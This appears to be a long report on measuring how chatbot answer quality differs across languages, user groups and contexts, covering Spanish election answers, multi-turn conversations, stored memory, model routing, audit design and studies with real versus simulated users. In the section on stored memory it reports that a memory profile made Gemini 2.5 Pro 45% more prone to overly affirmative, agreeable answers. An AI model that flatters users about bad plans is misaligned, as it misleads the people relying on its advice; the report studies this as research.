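About 64% of the decline came from answers that were basically right but omitted something a voter might need, such as a deadline. The share of answers that were false or out of date rose from 12% to 18%. An omission can still keep someone from voting. For example, some answers in the report didn't say that voters without the required identification could cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they confirm that the person can vote.

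Each model answered each question only once per language, so chance explains some of the differences. With 900 answers in each language, the margin of error for the 16-point gap would be about 4 points if the answers were independent. They aren't, because six models answered the same 150 questions. Even if the six answers to a question counted as one observation, the margin would be about 11 points, so the overall gap is very unlikely to be chance. The results for single models are less certain. Muse Spark, from Meta, fell from 61% to 38%, well outside the margin, but GPT-5.5's drop from 89% to 82% could be chance.

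Some of the Spanish questions were not equivalent to the English ones. In the two versions ISD printed, seven of the 150 Spanish questions leave out part of the English. For example, an English question about registering to vote in Pennsylvania also asks, "When is the deadline to register?", but the Spanish version doesn't. If analysts expected a deadline in both answers, the Spanish answer could lose marks for omitting something the question hadn't asked for. Two other Spanish questions don't name the state, although the researchers set the location to that state for most of the models. Another asks whether a newcomer to Ohio can register, while the English version asks whether they can vote.

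These ten questions can't explain the whole gap. Even if every model had answered all ten completely in English and none completely in Spanish, they would account for only 6.7 of the 16 points (10 / 150 = 6.7%). The real effect is probably much smaller, so most of the gap would remain with better translations.

Uneven grading could also have caused the gap. A language model first looked for errors in each answer, and such models can be more reliable in one language than another. The analysts then graded the answers themselves. They also reread 300 of them, from the questions with the largest differences between languages, with the English and Spanish side by side. This makes uneven grading a less likely explanation.

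The size of the gap may differ for other questions and states. ISD chose states with recent changes or disputes over election rules, where chatbots are more likely to be out of date. On questions containing false claims, the models rejected the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Fact-checkers have covered many of these claims, so the models had plenty of material to draw on.

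Another test in the same year also found worse service in Spanish, but of a different kind. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 32% of Spanish answers about voting were a refusal, an error or no answer at all, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The Spanish part of the test used only four questions, in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish, so many users who wanted to check an answer would have had to read English.

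An earlier test gives weaker evidence. In 2024, the news organizations Proof News and Factchequeado found incorrect information in more than half of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones, according to Fortune (2024). Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reports a total of 250 answers, 48% of which contained errors. If half of the answers were in each language, the error rate was about 10 points higher in Spanish, with a margin of error of 12 points, so the difference could have been due to chance.

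In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study of answers to news questions in 14 languages. Journalists from 22 broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found a significant problem in 45% of them. This is good evidence that the problems were not confined to English, but much weaker evidence about which language got the worst answers, because different journalists judged each language and some may have been stricter than others.

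### Languages without a test

The world has more than 7,000 languages, and *Global PIQA* covers about 2% of them. Even when a language has a test, it may cover only a skill on which gaps between languages are small, such as identifying a text's topic.

The average for tested languages with little online text probably overstates the quality of AI answers in untested languages. *Global PIQA* included a language only if researchers who spoke it took part, and such languages probably have more written material, and more attention from AI developers, than most of those left out.

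A language's score with one model also does not reliably predict its score with another, as the results for Tamil show. A bilingual speaker can ask an important question in both languages and check any disagreement against a reliable source. This would catch some omissions like those ISD found in Spanish, but it would miss errors that both answers share.

A community can find out whether a model is usable with far fewer than 11,829 questions. With 100 questions that native speakers have written or checked, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points, and a score of 60% has one of about 10. These margins are too wide to rank similar models, but narrow enough to distinguish a model that usually works in the language from one that often fails.

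## How much does quality depend on the task, the conversation and the product?

Published accuracy figures usually come from clean, complete questions that researchers send straight to a model. Chatbot users make typos, leave out details and add them later. The product they use may also store facts about them or switch models without telling them. These are all part of the context, which here means everything about a request other than the user's group. A single accuracy figure averages over contexts that differ between users.

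### Easy questions and repeated success

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 questions on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and the questions in each family test the same skill. Eighteen models answered each question six times.

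The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their estimated chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers, averaged 86%. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, that figure would be only about 61%, so the mistakes must cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, where trying again doesn't help.

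Reliability also depended on the task. Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the top five, passed this test on 97.5% of the families about mathematics and following symbolic rules, but on only 69.9% of those about interpreting images. Its overall score of 80.5% is therefore a poor guide for someone who mostly sends it photographs. Most users would see fewer failures than these figures suggest, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong.

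### Wording and typing errors

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that changing only the formatting of prompts shifted the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, by as much as 76 points.

Some of this sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 wordings. When a program scored Gemma 2 by the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, its accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an LLM judge read the model's written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

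A steady average can still hide differences between users. Human graders checked the answers to 300 of the questions under all 12 wordings. For 27% of these questions, some wordings led to a right answer and others to a wrong one. These differences mostly cancel out in the average, but a user who chooses a bad wording still gets a wrong answer.

Typing errors are less likely to cancel out. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. The most damaging change to individual words, such as a typing error or a split word, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points. Paraphrases written by another model lowered it by 0.4. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 points from the word changes and 5.7 from the paraphrases.

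These figures reflect the most harmful change on each test, so a typical mistake lowers scores by less. Typing errors alone lowered Claude's score on the MMLU exam by about 2%. Letting Claude reason step by step reduced the average loss from the most harmful changes only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

A group that makes more typing errors will therefore get worse answers. The same errors can also hurt some groups more than others, as they did in the Rufus audit.

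### Requests spread over several messages

People often start with a vague request and fill in the details as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured how this affects answer quality by splitting 600 complete requests into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

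Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% when the original requests were reworded as smaller pieces and sent over several messages. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Over several messages, the models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then keep relying on their wrong guesses.

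Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and found that the best results fell much less than the average. The 90th percentile of the scores fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. Two people who gave a model the same information could therefore get answers of very different quality.

Restating everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59 to 77, still well below its 93 on complete requests. Few real users hold back information this methodically. But the simulated conversations had two advantages that real ones don't guarantee. They always supplied all the facts eventually, and they counted as successes if any answer along the way was correct.

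Newer models still lose accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

The loss is smaller on factual questions. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) simulated 1.5 million conversations in which ten models had to combine several facts. Scores fell by 17% when the models relied on memory and by 11.7% when they could draw on passages from a search system. With search, turning the question into a list of clues lowered scores by 5.8 points on average, and spreading the clues over several messages did not lower them further. The search system often found worse passages for the reworded question.

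The loss also varied greatly between models. With search, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points and Gemma 4 31B only 0.7. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 5 points higher than Gemma on complete questions but the same in conversation, so choosing Llama for its higher benchmark score would have brought no benefit there.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses follow-up questions from real patients. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the patients' first questions and 59.0 on their next ones. Using real follow-ups makes the test more realistic, but the drop in score is harder to interpret because a follow-up may be more difficult than the question before it.

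### Stored memory

Remembering information about users often doesn't improve a chatbot's answers. Annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared answers written with and without stored information about the user. They preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. Memory helped more often than it hurt for GPT and Claude, but the reverse was true for Gemini.

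Models with memory have difficulty ignoring stored preferences that are irrelevant to a request. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people identified 86% of the cases in which a stored preference was irrelevant, while the models identified between 6% and 38%. When a user who liked lively reunions asked about a gift for a cat, one model's answer shifted toward party ideas because of that preference.

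Memory can also make a chatbot too agreeable. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. A memory profile raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's tendency to give overly affirmative answers by 45%. A chatbot may therefore give new and long-standing users different advice about the same bad plan.

### Which model answers

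Chatbot users may not know which model they are talking to. The abstract of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, reproduced on Hugging Face's *Daily Papers*, describes a router that chooses between a fast model and one that reasons for longer. The router considers the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". A user who knows to add those words can get a different model for the same question.

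Once users reach a usage limit, a mini version of each model answers their questions. Users on subscription plans with lower limits will therefore get more of their answers from the smaller models. OpenAI's abstract gives no figure for the loss in quality, but Kelly and colleagues' results suggest it can be large on some questions. GPT-6 Astra answered 96.8% of their questions correctly on a single try, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna answered 74.8%.

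Suppose one product used both of these models, and the smaller one answered 10% of group A's questions and 40% of group B's. Group A would get right answers 94.6% of the time and group B 88.0%. A paired-prompt audit of either model would not detect this 6.6-point gap in the accuracy users experience.

Product settings also affect quality, as when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 67.6% of question families at higher effort, but only 35.3% at lower effort. Lowering the effort made almost no difference to Gemini 4 Neon.

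A product's hidden instructions can have a similar effect. In the memory experiment, annotators preferred the answer without memory in 41.9% of comparisons, and this share rose to 49.3% when the models were instructed to personalize more aggressively.

Companies' own reports are of limited help in tracking how answer quality changes over time. In its *GPT-5.6 August Update*, OpenAI compares a new model with the one ChatGPT used before, but warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable because its graders, test data and policies change.

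### Measuring group and context together

An audit that compares answer quality between groups in one context can't show whether the gap is the same in others. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) come close to testing differences between both groups and contexts. They gave 15 models the same emotional situations with different user profiles in memory. Several of the stronger models interpreted the situations more accurately when the profile described a socially advantaged person. To find out whether memory widens the gap, an auditor would also have to measure the gap for the same people with memory switched off.

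A crossed design does this by testing every group cue in every context, with the same questions throughout. The auditor can then split each score into parts:

score = average + group + context + (group × context) + item + run

The group part is how much better or worse a group does across all contexts, and the context part is how much a context raises or lowers everyone's scores. The group × context part, called an interaction, is how much a particular group gains or loses in a particular context beyond those two effects. The item part reflects the difficulty of the question, and the run part is chance.

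Suppose an audit produces these percentages of good answers:

| | Clean single questions | Long conversations with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 78 |
| Group B | 90 | 70 |
| Gap | 0 | 8 |

The overall average is 82. Group B averages 2 points below that across both contexts, and long conversations average 8 points below it across both groups. Adding these effects predicts 82 − 2 − 8 = 72 for group B in long conversations. The actual score is 70, so the interaction accounts for the other 2 points.

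The average gap of 4 points overstates the problem for people who ask clean single questions and is only half the gap for people in long, error-filled conversations. The average also depends on the mix of contexts in the test. If long conversations made up only 10% of the test, the same chatbot would have an average gap of 0.8 points.

The example can't show whether the length of the conversation or the typing errors caused the gap. To separate the two, the auditor would also need to test short questions with errors and long conversations without them.

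Detecting an interaction, where a gap differs between contexts, takes more data than detecting a simple gap of the same size. In the earlier sample-size example, detecting a 3-point gap took about 870 pairs of answers. Showing that a gap is 3 points larger in one context than in another would take about 1,740 pairs in each context, four times as many in total, because the comparison includes the uncertainty of both gaps.

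### More questions, more contexts or more repetitions?

A small pilot study can show where the uncertainty in an audit comes from. Suppose the auditor asks N questions in each of C contexts and collects K answers per group each time. Leaving out some smaller terms, the variance of the average gap is:

τ²/C + ω²/N + 2σ²/(C × N × K)

This extends the earlier formula for repeated test cases to several contexts, with τ for how much the true gap varies between them. Suppose the pilot gives τ = 4 points and the same values as before for ω, the variation between questions (20 points), and σ², the chance variation in a single answer (0.15):

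| Design | Contexts | Questions | Answers per group each time | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 200 | 1 | ±6.1 points |
| Twice the repetitions | 4 | 200 | 2 | ±5.5 points |
| Twice the questions | 4 | 400 | 1 | ±5.1 points |
| Twice the contexts | 8 | 200 | 1 | ±4.8 points |

The last three designs all need 3,200 answers, so adding contexts is the best use of the money. This assumes the auditor wants to generalize to similar contexts. If the auditor cares only about the original four, the first term drops out and adding questions becomes the best choice, with a margin of ±3.3 points.

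The method comes from generalizability theory, which researchers have long used to plan language exams. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates it on artificial data representing language models that grade students' writing. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt had an agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The reliability of a single grade fell to 0.74 once Kishore allowed for other acceptable prompts and models. Five runs of the same setup raised it only to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

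Messing found a similar pattern in real data from a safety benchmark. The choice of LLM judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Repetition and the wording of the prompt each accounted for less than 0.5%, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. A wording that raised one judge's scores lowered another's, so an analysis without the interaction would have suggested that wording hardly mattered. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design cost 120 times as much and gained only another 5%.

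A pilot with few contexts gives only a rough idea of how much those contexts differ. For example, Kishore's estimate of how much three models differed in strictness was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

### Can an auditor find a gap anywhere?

An auditor can always test another context, such as a new language, product setting or kind of typing error. If a chatbot treats two groups identically and the auditor tests 20 independent contexts at the 5% significance level, the chance of finding at least one false gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. A company could also hide real gaps by reporting only the contexts in which its product shows none. Messing cites a study in which a dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68% of significant effects just by choosing the model and the prompt.

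Correcting for the number of tests guards against false alarms, but an audit can still find real gaps in contexts that hardly anyone encounters. For example, a chatbot might serve one group worse when every third word is misspelled. That gap could be real and still have little effect on the service the group usually receives.

The best protection is to choose the contexts before seeing any results, base the choice on records of how people use the product, and publish the result for every context tested. Messing recommends running the pilot on the factors that vary in use. Similarly, Kishore says that deciding which prompts count as equivalent is a judgement about what the test should measure and can't be settled by statistics.

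Records of use can mislead an audit if they describe only the average user. Suppose long conversations with typing errors make up 5% of all requests but 30% of those from people who read and write with difficulty. A sample of all requests would include few of these conversations, so the audit could miss conditions that are common for those people. Where the records allow it, the auditor should draw contexts from each group's requests. The auditor should also add rare, high-stakes situations, such as medical emergencies, before testing begins.

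An unexpected gap in some other context may still be real. The auditor can check by testing again with new requests, since a gap that arose by chance is unlikely to reappear.

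## What do tests with real people show that simulated users miss?

An audit that sends the same request for every group leaves out most of what users do. Two travelers might each have an aching calf after a long flight. One tells the chatbot about the flight, and the other writes only that their leg hurts. The flight is a good reason to suspect a blood clot, but the chatbot won't have that information about the second traveler unless it asks. Even if it advises both to see a doctor that day, one of them may wait. If members of one group more often leave out the flight or put off seeing the doctor, the chatbot will help them less, but a paired-prompt audit won't detect the gap.

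Real groups therefore differ in more than their mix of easy and hard requests, which was the only difference between the groups that scored 84% and 78% in the earlier example. To measure the help that users actually get, researchers can recruit people or have a language model play the user. Simulation is far cheaper, but it is useful only if the simulated user behaves like the person it replaces.

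### How groups write to chatbots

In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) asked 1,000 native English speakers in Britain and the United States to place themselves on a social ladder from 1 to 10 and to share their recent chatbot prompts. Prompts averaged 27.0 words among people on the bottom three rungs, 22.3 among those in the middle, and 18.4 among those on the top three. The top group also used slightly more abstract words. Both differences between the top and bottom groups were statistically significant.

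People in the middle and top groups also used chatbots more often for writing, coding and data analysis, while people in the bottom group more often used them to brainstorm, chat or ask general-knowledge questions. When asking about money, the bottom group asked how to reduce debt and the top group asked how to invest.

The paper's abstract also links lower status to greeting and thanking the chatbot, but the evidence is weak. Such phrases appeared in 6.3% of prompts from the bottom group and 4.3% from the top group, and the difference was not significant. The participants were crowdworkers, and some may have had a chatbot invent their prompts. The researchers did not score any answers, and a longer prompt could contain more useful detail or more clutter, so we can't tell from the study which group got better help.

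Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested whether phrasing changes the answer. They had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used features that linguists have found more common among women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other was more direct and used "I" instead of "we". Four models then answered both versions.

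The version with more hedging and more "we" generally got replies that were easier to read and less formal. According to the abstract, these replies were also shorter, but the difference in word count was significant only for GPT-4's emails. Whether the model was asked to sign off with a woman's or a man's name made no significant difference, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that names barely affect average quality.

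A plainer email may be better, so these results don't show worse service. They also don't show how often real women get plainer replies, because GPT-4 wrote the prompts and put several of the features into each one. In one large collection of real chats, hedges appeared in about 5% of prompts and tag questions such as "isn't it?" in under 1%. The method in *Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025) is even further removed from real users, because a model rephrased requests as a member of each group might. This risks testing the model's caricature of the group.

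### A medical trial with and without people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much of a model's ability is lost when a person uses it. They gave each of 1,298 people in the UK up to two of ten written descriptions of a patient's symptoms. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

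The researchers randomly assigned each person either to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with language models simulating the patients.

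| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

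Part of the loss occurred before the model answered. In conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out symptoms. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those.

People also often didn't use a correct suggestion when the model gave one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that people finally listed, 39% were relevant, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

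The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The simulated patients did not reproduce these problems well. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either in all ten attempts or in none, while real people's choices varied much more. They also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. If they had predicted this perfectly, people's scores would have risen by 10 points for every 10-point rise in the simulated patients' scores, a slope of 1. For naming conditions, the slopes for the three models were between −0.17 and −0.01. The margins of error were wide because there were only ten scenarios, but an auditor could not use such results to estimate how real people would do.

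The participants described invented symptoms and had nothing at stake, whereas a frightened patient might be more or less thorough. The three models date from 2024. Newer ones probably have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether such gains would reach users. The main results do not compare groups of users, but they show that most of a model's medical knowledge can fail to reach the person asking, so even a moderate difference in how groups converse could produce a large gap in the help they get.

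### Shopping tasks and dialect

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared how well one AI agent served different groups of real people. They used τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests to an online shop, such as returning an order, by changing the shop's database. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers instead recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and had each complete four of 18 tasks by chatting with an agent based on GPT-4o.

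Everyone worked from written instructions, and the researchers assigned the tasks at random. A conversation counted as a success only if the database ended up exactly as it should and the agent had given the customer all the required information. There were about 40 people in each group, apart from the oldest speakers of African American English, of whom the researchers could find only 22. These are the success rates in the United States:

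| Participants | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| Black speakers of African American English | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% | 39.4% |
| Gap in points | 8.2 | 12.3 | 18.7 | 11.2 |

The overall gap is unlikely to be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, speakers of Standard American English still had about 1.8 times the odds of success.

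The researchers also conclude that the gap grows with age, but this is less certain. The gap was 10.5 points wider in the oldest group than in the youngest, but the margin of error for this difference is about 17 points, based on a rough calculation from the success rates.

In the other countries, the researchers recruited only people aged 18 to 34. The success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. With 40 people per group, however, only differences of about 11 points or more would stand out from chance, so smaller gaps could exist.

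The agent often took the right action with the wrong details, such as returning the wrong item. This happened in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American English and 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations from across the study and judged that the user was responsible for 62% of the failures and the agent for 24%. This doesn't excuse the agent, which should ask what the user means when a request is unclear.

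The cause of the gap is unclear. One group was white and the other Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between them. Participants reported their own dialect, which doesn't show how much of it they used when typing. Unlike the medical trial, the study also had no control group. The same people might have had a gap when using an ordinary web form too, and its size is unknown.

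### How closely simulated customers match real ones

To compare real and simulated customers, Seshadri and colleagues first had GPT-4o play both customer and agent five times on each task. The number of successes, from none to five, put each task at one of six levels of difficulty, and the researchers picked three tasks from each level. They then calculated:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

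Here hᵢ is the success rate with human customers at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. An error of zero means the two rates matched at every level. The formula ignores the sign of each difference, so overestimates at one level can't cancel out underestimates at another.

At the hardest level, the simulated customers never succeeded, but people in the United States succeeded 30.8% of the time. At the level where simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time, the people succeeded only 39.0% of the time. The weighted average difference between the two groups across all six levels was 15.1 percentage points.

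Some of this error would arise even if simulated customers behaved exactly like people. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some tasks labeled impossible were merely hard. With only 40 people in a group, chance alone would also produce an error of about 5 points.

These problems affect all the groups in much the same way, so they can't easily explain why the error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. Among people aged 18 to 34, the error was also larger in India (18.9 points), Nigeria (17.6) and Kenya (15.6) than for speakers of Standard American English (13.0).

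On average across the six levels, the simulated customers succeeded 50% of the time, almost exactly the rate for speakers of Standard American English but nearly 11 points above the rate for speakers of African American English. A company that tested the agent only with simulated customers would therefore have overestimated how often speakers of African American English succeed.

The result also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 of the benchmark's shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may give clearer explanations, or its training data may have included the benchmark's tasks. Switching the customer model changed the score by almost as much as the difference between the two dialect groups.

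Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39% of their messages and asked questions in 19%, about twice the rates for people. Among the failed conversations that the researchers read, the agent was at fault in 49% of those with simulated customers, twice the share for those with people. A developer who relied on simulation would therefore spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping it deal with unclear or incomplete requests. Telling the simulated customers to be less polite brought them closer to some of the groups they had matched worst.

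### When a model plays a member of a group

The researchers had removed clues to the customer's identity from the task instructions, so the simulated customers could not reveal differences between groups. An auditor might try to fix this by telling the model to play, say, an older Black customer. Research on simulated survey respondents suggests that this could produce differences that don't exist among real people.

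In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of real people and asked the models to answer survey questions as those people would. The real answers came from the General Social Survey in the United States and the World Values Survey in 63 countries. On a question about confidence in banks, people's political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in the real answers but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers.

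The share explained is the variance between the groups' averages divided by the total variance. For two groups of equal size, 1.5% means the averages are about a quarter of a standard deviation apart, so knowing someone's politics barely helps predict their answer. At 67%, the averages are nearly three standard deviations apart and the groups hardly overlap.

The models exaggerated the influence of demographics for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger models were no better than the smallest. They also predicted individual answers no better than a table listing the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the World Values Survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best simple method.

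Survey opinions differ from the way someone describes a problem to a chatbot, so these figures don't carry over directly to conversations. They still suggest that an auditor can miss a real gap by using simulated users with no identity, or find a false one by assigning them identities.

### Similar advice, unequal benefit

Even when a chatbot gives two groups equally good answers, one may benefit more. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They randomly gave half a business adviser on WhatsApp based on GPT-4, and the other half an online training guide.

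The adviser had no significant effect on average. But among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, revenues and profits fell by nearly 10% compared with similar owners who got the guide. Among owners who had been doing better than the median, revenues and profits rose by about 15%, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The gain is less certain than the loss, with p-values of 0.09 and 0.02 respectively after correction for multiple tests. The adviser's effects did not differ significantly between men and other participants.

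Struggling and successful owners asked about similar topics and got similar advice, usually a list of suggestions. They differed in which suggestions they followed. Struggling owners more often cut prices or bought advertising, which reduced their profit on each sale or raised their costs without bringing in enough customers. Successful owners more often picked ideas that suited their business. One rented out gaming accessories at a cybercafe, and another sold cold sodas to people waiting at a car wash.

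The same suggestion can be worse advice for one owner than for another, so the owners' own choices may not fully explain the losses. Cutting prices may be harmless to a thriving shop but ruinous to one that barely breaks even. An adviser that asked about profit margins before suggesting a discount might have prevented some of the losses. Someone who scored the advice without knowing the owner's finances would miss this problem.

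### Separating a group's requests from its treatment

A group may get worse results because of what its members ask or because of how the system responds to them. Randomly assigning tasks, as Seshadri and colleagues did, helps separate these causes by giving every group the same mix of easy and hard requests on average. People still use their own words and decide what to mention, so the test keeps much of the variation that a paired-prompt audit removes. However, it leaves out the requests people would have chosen themselves. For example, someone who has never returned an online order may do badly when assigned that task, even if they would never attempt it in daily life.

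Randomly assigning tasks also doesn't make the groups alike in other ways, such as typing skill or patience. The Kenyan experiment avoided much of this problem by also randomizing who got the assistant. Suppose 70% of group A succeed at a task with an assistant and 60% without one, while 60% of group B succeed with it and 55% without. The gap between the groups is 10 points with the assistant, but it would be 5 points without it. The other 5 points arise because the assistant raises group A's success rate by 10 points and group B's by only 5.

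When researchers have only existing recordings or logs, they can match people instead. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues compared speech recognition errors for 73 Black and 42 white speakers, matching the recordings by age and gender. The systems got far more words wrong for Black speakers, but the matching didn't rule out other causes. The recordings of Black speakers came from one collection of interviews and those of white speakers from another, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*, so the microphones, background noise or subject matter could have differed.

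The researchers therefore also compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The gap was just as large, so differences in vocabulary and grammar can't explain it. But the recordings could still have differed in other ways.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares speakers within a single dataset of speech from mobile phones, and reports that Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine models tested. This makes it unlikely that the original gap came only from combining two collections. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) cites an evaluation of 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, in which the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents did not consistently shrink in newer systems.

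Matching controls only for the traits that researchers match on, and it can discard a lot of data, as it did in the Bing study. Regression keeps everyone's data and estimates the gap between people who are alike on the traits in the regression model. Seshadri and colleagues used regression to get their figure of 1.8 times the odds. Regression is reliable only if the model describes the effects of those traits correctly, and it can't adjust for anything the researchers didn't measure, such as how fast people type.

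Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. Suppose a chatbot often misunderstands one group, whose members then have to send more messages. An analysis that compares only conversations of the same length would miss part of the harm it was meant to measure. Auditors should therefore adjust for things settled before the conversation began, such as the difficulty of the task, and not for anything the chatbot may have influenced.

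Otis and colleagues point out that their adviser had no information about an owner beyond the text of the messages, so an owner's background could affect the advice only through those messages. By controlling for the content of the questions, they could estimate how the advice affected what owners did next. The estimate is only as good as the software's summary of each question, and the method would fail for a chatbot that also had a stored profile of the user.

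An auditor who finds a gap between real users can look for its cause with a paired-prompt audit. In the shopping study, for example, people who speak both dialects could reword some of the original opening messages in the other dialect without changing the details, and the auditor could send both versions to the agent many times. If the reworded messages succeeded more often, dialect would be part of the cause. If they did no better, the auditor could add the details that people had left out.

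### What it costs to test with people

Paying people to take part need not be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid £2.25 per person, about £2,900 in total. But they also needed seven doctors to write and review the scenarios, three pilot studies and nearly two months to collect the data. When a fault in the connection to the models cut off some conversations, they had to replace 98 participants, whereas researchers using simulated users can run the conversations again.

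Detecting small gaps requires large studies. If about half of all conversations succeed, detecting a 3-point gap takes roughly 4,350 conversations per group by the formula used earlier. If each person has four conversations, that means nearly 1,100 people per group, and somewhat more in practice because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. The shopping study had about 120 speakers of Standard American English and 100 of African American English, enough to detect an 11-point gap but probably not a 3-point one.

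Recruitment can bias the results too. The medical trial, the shopping study and the survey of prompts all relied mainly on Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research. Bean and colleagues chose participants to reflect the UK population, but even a balanced sample from such a site contains few people who struggle with computers. Bassignana and colleagues expect differences between social classes to be larger in the general population than in their sample. The Kenyan researchers recruited through online advertisements. Their participants were 26 years old on average, and more than half had completed college.

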